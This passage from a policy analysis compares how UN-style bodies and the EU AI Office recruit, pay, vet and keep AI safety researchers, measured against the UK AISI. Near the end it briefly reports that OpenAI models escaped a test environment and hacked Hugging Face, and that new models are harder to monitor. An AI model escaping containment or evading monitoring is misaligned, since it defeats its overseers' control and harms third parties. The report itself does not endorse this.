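A common job classification system sets the grade of each UN post, as FICSA's *ICSC Appointment Types and Staff Categories* describes. An employer cannot simply raise a P-3 post to P-5 for an outstanding candidate. Vacancies also usually require a master's degree and at least two years of relevant work for P-2, five for P-3, seven for P-4 and ten for P-5. A candidate with only a bachelor's degree normally needs two more years.

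The usual UN appointment rules are a bad fit for a field in which someone can become a leading specialist in three years. Xander Davies was leading AISI's red team at 25, but under those rules he would probably have qualified for a P-2 post at best. That post pays about £74,900 after tax in London, slightly more than an AISI Level 5 salary, so pay would be the smaller problem. The larger one is that a P-2 is a junior official, and a talented 25-year-old would be taking instructions from people who had never trained a model.

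Experience rules are workable for the IAEA because a nuclear engineer with 15 years' experience has usually learned a great deal that still applies. An AI body would do better to test candidates' skills, as AISI does in its technical interviews, and base their grades on the results. It would need to write this into its staff rules before hiring, since later changes could require its members' consent.

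Hiring is also slow. The UN Secretariat aims to select a candidate within 120 days of advertising a post, and it has often missed that target. AISI sought class approvals because its candidates were used to receiving an offer and starting work within about a week. The UN target also excludes the time a successful candidate may need to give notice, pass a medical check and move to another country. If those steps take three months, the post is vacant for seven. A researcher on a two-year tour who needs six months to settle in would then be fully productive for only 18 of the 31 months between the advertisement and the end of the tour, or 58%.

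A developer can make a competing offer long before the UN has finished its shortlist. Candidates with a strong sense of mission may wait, but a body that hires slowly loses some of the people who were willing to accept less money.

### Security vetting

An international AI body would hold developers' secrets and perhaps dangerous findings, so it would need to vet its staff. It could check references, criminal records and work history. But it would have no intelligence service or police force, and only national governments can run the deeper checks that AISI prefers for its national security work.

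Leaving vetting to governments would conflict with Article 100, because a state that vets its citizens can also decide which of them get hired. The UN faced this problem early. In 1952 and 1953 Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed American staff who had refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about communism, and the UN's own tribunal awarded several of them compensation. President Truman then ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN. The checks lasted until 1984, when a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization, that they violated freedom of speech.

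An international AI body could require clearance only for certain posts, but the United States and China would still not accept each other's clearances. It would be more practical for the body to rely on its own checks, limit what each researcher can see and record what they open. Developers might find this insufficient and share less. If so, a British researcher with counter-terrorist clearance would be better placed at AISI, which recognises that clearance.

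### The UN's budget crisis

Candidates for UN jobs in 2026 also have to consider whether the post will last. The Secretary-General's revised 2026 budget proposed abolishing close to a fifth of the Secretariat's regular posts. According to FICSA, workforce cuts across the UN system saved more than $1bn in 2025 alone. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 António Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3bn, a further cut of 1.2%, with more staff moves and some posts lost or downgraded.

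Cash shortages have been as much of a problem as the budget itself. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget would run out of money after August unless members paid more of what they owed. The United States was on course to owe about $1.8bn by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). An old rule also required the UN to return unspent money to members who had never paid it. The General Assembly suspended that rule for four years, which Ramanathan compared to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

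The outlook briefly improved that month. Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026) reported that, according to an official there, no more cuts or layoffs were planned for the time being. But the October proposal shows how quickly that can change. Meanwhile, AISI received another £120m.

Governments could fund a new AI body separately, so the crisis need not leave it short of money. But a body that depended on regular UN contributions could have all its posts approved and no cash to fill them. It would also be recruiting while thousands of UN staff were looking for new jobs. Many would be well qualified for its policy and administrative posts, and member states might press it to hire them, but few would be frontier AI researchers.

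### How proposals for an AI body would staff it

The best-known proposals for international AI institutions cover powers in much more detail than pay. Several would avoid having to compete with industry salaries because they need few permanent researchers. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, recommended a small AI office within the Secretariat that would draw on existing UN agencies. It considered a full international agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

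The General Assembly took a similar approach in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and cannot be UN employees. At most two can share a nationality or an employer. This gives the UN leading scientists' time without having to match their salaries. The arrangement suits a body that reviews published evidence and writes reports, but it would not produce a team that could spend six weeks attacking a new model. The nationality limit is also much tighter than the Secretariat's ranges, allowing only two Americans among the 40 members.

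In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries. One of their models was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and assesses countries largely with experts borrowed from other members. An AI body built that way could borrow assessors from AISI and its counterparts, and the assessors would stay on their national pay. It would depend on those institutes remaining well staffed and on states accepting one another's experts.

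In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an international AI safety project modelled on large scientific collaborations, and warned that it could draw safety researchers away from the developers, where the most advanced models are. This matters less if Irving is right that companies' safety teams have settled on too narrow a set of ideas. The warning also assumes that the project could recruit those researchers. On a UN salary, recruitment would depend on the same minority who now choose AISI.

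Bengio's International AI Safety Report is already produced across borders without an international payroll. Its authors come from universities and other institutions, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. AISI provides the secretariat, whose staff stayed on British employment terms, including a technical allowance where the job qualified for one.

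## The EU AI Office as a test under a supranational staff statute

The European Commission's AI Office serves 27 countries and employs technical AI staff directly, which most of these proposals avoid. It hires under the EU's Staff Regulations and a companion set of rules for non-permanent staff, which apply across the EU's institutions much as the common system applies across UN agencies. The office is the closest existing example of how an international AI organisation would recruit, but it is an imperfect test because EU countries have more in common than the members of a global body would, and because the office is a regulator while AISI only tests and advises.

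The office opened in mid-2024 to put the EU's AI Act into effect. Its job includes overseeing developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

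### Contracts and selection

The Commission has four main kinds of staff. Officials have permanent jobs, which they normally win in EU-wide competitions. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work, and contract agents add capacity where the Commission has too few officials, according to a European Commission vacancy notice (2026). Public employers in the member states lend seconded national experts to the Commission and keep paying their salaries.

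The office's latest technical jobs are for contract agents. In the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the department that houses the office estimated it would have about 40 such vacancies during 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Technology specialists belong to Function Group IV, the highest group for contract staff, which covers grades 13 to 18.

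Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, one of them thoroughly. The language rule probably excludes few candidates, since English is an EU language and most European researchers speak it in addition to their own. The citizenship rule excludes far more. Unlike AISI's rule for technical jobs, it bars Britons, and Americans such as Xander Davies, unless they also hold an EU passport.

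Applicants register in the database of EPSO, the EU's staff selection office, and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a vacancy comes up, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Neither guarantees an offer. Someone who applied on the deadline, 8 September 2026, for a job starting in 2027 would wait between four and sixteen months to start.

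Some candidates take other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His claim appeared in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an autumn 2025 article in the AI news publication Transformer. The article gave no figures, but the delay is long enough to make the claim plausible. AISI sought class approvals to avoid such delays.

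### Pay compared with AISI

Transformer found salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 a year in the office's recent adverts, or roughly $4,600 to $10,000 a month. At $1.34 to the pound, the top of that range compares with AISI's highest advertised salary as follows:

$120,000 ÷ 1.34 = £89,600, which is 62% of £145,000

The bottom of the range, £41,000, is 63% of AISI's lowest technical salary.

Tax closes much of the pay gap. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, only an EU tax that the institution deducts, and those who move to Belgium for the job usually get an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic pay. If the allowance and the EU tax roughly cancel out, the best-paid specialist takes home about £89,600, compared with £88,600 for an AISI Level 7 researcher. At the bottom of the pay scales, an EU recruit takes home about £41,000 and an AISI recruit about £48,300.

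András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales gave the Commission little flexibility to lure people from companies. He is right, but the rigidity matters less in competition with AISI than the advertised salaries suggest. The pay scales do more harm to young specialists, because a contract agent's starting grade, like a UN recruit's, depends on qualifications and experience.

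### Who the office has hired

The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when the office opened, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later the office had just over 125 and wanted 35 more by the end of 2025, Transformer reported. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. The office therefore took up to two years to reach its planned size and probably missed its 2025 target.

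Most of those people do not test models. Virkkunen said over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 in July. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people at the end of that month, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills all 40 new jobs in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111.

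Transformer reported that the office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Early recruits to the safety unit included the researcher Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and Simon Möller from Google. Of the three, only Möller came from a company that builds frontier models. The Commission has not published a total, so these hires show only that the office can attract some people with relevant experience.

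The AI Office had much more trouble filling its two senior technical posts. When it opened, it lacked only a lead scientific adviser and a head of AI safety, and expected to announce both no earlier than that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). It named a head of AI safety 18 months later. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) described Delescluse as having two decades of experience in digital policy, a different background from that of Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

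The search for a scientific adviser took longer still. The Commission first looked among its own staff (MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*). In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that few officials would have the right credentials, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. Outside applications closed in December 2024. The office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, as its enforcement powers began (the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). The post had been empty for about 26 months, including all of the office's preparation for enforcement.

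### Criticism and the Commission's reply

Members of the European Parliament have complained about pay and staff numbers. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped shape the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Axel Voss, a German member, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them. By July 2026 they had about a third of that. In the autumn, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The newsletter also summarised a New York Times investigation which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

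Researchers outside the Parliament have asked for more staff too. Eight think tanks called for the enforcement team to grow from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of their letter. Signatories of a second open letter in November, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the law's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

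Replying to the Parliament, Virkkunen stressed the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff and the help the unit gets from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission has also pointed to the 40 new jobs and to a panel of 60 outside experts. These points address doubts about the staff's skills better than doubts about their number. The 40 jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel them.

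### A mission with legal force

The office can offer researchers a part in enforcing the law, which AISI cannot. An AISI researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer and advise ministers. At the AI Office, the same finding could lead to an order to fix the model, and to a fine if the company refuses. Careers advisers to people worried about AI use this to promote the office. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* presents the safety unit as enforcing "the world's first binding legal framework for frontier AI safety and security".

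Enforcement has begun slowly. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and asked additional questions of companies whose models may pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents and of reports that new models are harder to monitor, Uuk wrote. No fine has followed so far.

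The law also has gaps where safety researchers may most want it to apply. OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times found that it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The newspaper also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. A researcher who joined to hold companies to account could find the Commission's leaders unwilling to use their powers.

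### A legal right to models

Article 92 of the AI Act sets out how the office can gain access to a model. The office normally starts by requesting information. If the answers are not enough to judge a company's compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can request access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

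AISI has no such right, so on paper the AI Office has a better offer for people who test models. Its staff could also criticise a company without fear that it would withhold its next model in retaliation. But the EU's power mainly covers models already on the European market, while AISI's most attractive work is on models that the public cannot yet use. A company that faces fines may also share only what the law requires.

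The missing power mattered in the spring of 2026. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement in April, but no public report shows that the office ever obtained the model. The Commission tried for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI voluntarily agreed to share a cybersecurity model with the office. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the office would secure access to Mythos if needed once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

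Anthropic instead chose ENISA as its first EU partner, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The American export order of 12 June then cut the agency off, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, the AI Office had held its legal powers for more than five weeks, but the access still came from an agreement and went to an agency that does not enforce the AI Act. ENISA had got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so the long wait for Mythos was due more to Anthropic and the US government than to EU procedures.

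Whether the legal right attracts recruits therefore depends on how the office uses it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, without relying on what developers say. Security researchers would find that work much more attractive than reading companies' answers to questionnaires, but the office would need more testers than it now has.

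### Publishing and leaving

The Staff Regulations are fairly generous about publishing. Under Article 17a, staff who want to publish something about the EU's work must tell their institution first. The institution has 30 working days to object, and can do so only if it can show that publication would seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in time, the author can go ahead, whereas UN staff must wait for approval.

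This rule helps researchers who want to write about open models or testing methods. It helps less with findings about a particular company, because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and confidential information it obtains. Evidence in an investigation would presumably stay secret at least until the case ended. The office also seems to want investigators more than authors. Its listed tasks for technology specialists include building benchmarks, running evaluations and joining investigations, but not writing papers, whereas AISI advertises opportunities to publish.

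The contracts suit a tour of duty in one respect, since a specialist can leave after a year or stay for up to six. But turnover makes the longer stay much more valuable to the office. If a recruit needs six months to learn the job and the post is empty for nine months between occupants, as assumed earlier for international bodies, the post is fully productive 81% of the time when its holders stay six years and 29% when they stay one. For the recruit, one guaranteed year is a weak reason to move to Brussels and give up shares in an AI developer.

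The Staff Regulations also require staff to declare any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their recent work and could conflict with the EU's interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. This protects the credibility of the office's investigations, but it could delay a tester's return to a better-paid job at an AI developer.

### Which problems come from the staff rules

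The citizenship requirement is the clearest case. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small, even for an employer with more jobs to offer. The rules allow the Commission to make exceptions, but it offers none in its 2026 call. Its panel of 60 experts, who serve two-year terms, partly gets around the problem. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists an Egyptian researcher among the members, who sign declarations of confidentiality. Panel members can advise on an investigation, but they cannot replace full-time testers.

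The staff rules do not require the office to balance the 27 nationalities, but Transformer reported that pressure to do so had slowed hiring. The Commission's 2026 vacancy notice lists 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but says that recruitment is on merit and that no posts are reserved. Baneth attributed the pressure to an implicit political wish for a diverse staff.

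The AI Office's low pay is partly a choice. The Commission could pay some specialists considerably more without changing the rules by hiring them as temporary agents, who are on the same salary scale as officials. That scale goes far higher than the one for contract agents. However, temporary agents, unlike contract agents, generally need posts approved by the EU's budget authorities. Hiring contract agents makes it easier to add staff but limits what the office can pay them.

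Money may explain the office's small size better than staff rules do. Transformer cited figures that put its funding at €46.5m, or about £41m, compared with the £100m AISI started with. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, a little over two years after its launch, while the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people at the same age. The office therefore had about 41% of AISI's money and 44% of its staff. The comparison is rough, since the two budgets cover different work and not everyone in the safety unit is technical, but it suggests that nationality rules and slow selection explain little of the difference in size.

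Other problems would have arisen under almost any staff rules. The Commission first looked for a scientific adviser among its own officials, which the rules did not require. Pal said that European AI experts tended to choose the United States or cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam over Brussels. AISI benefits from being in London. Some researchers would also dislike a regulator's work, which involves building legal cases as well as testing models. Uuk told Transformer that many people at AISI may focus entirely on advanced models even though it is not a regulator, and that it was hard to understand why the AI Office was much less ambitious. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Their reasons are not public, but both had already accepted a public salary, so they must have preferred AISI's better pay or something else about it.
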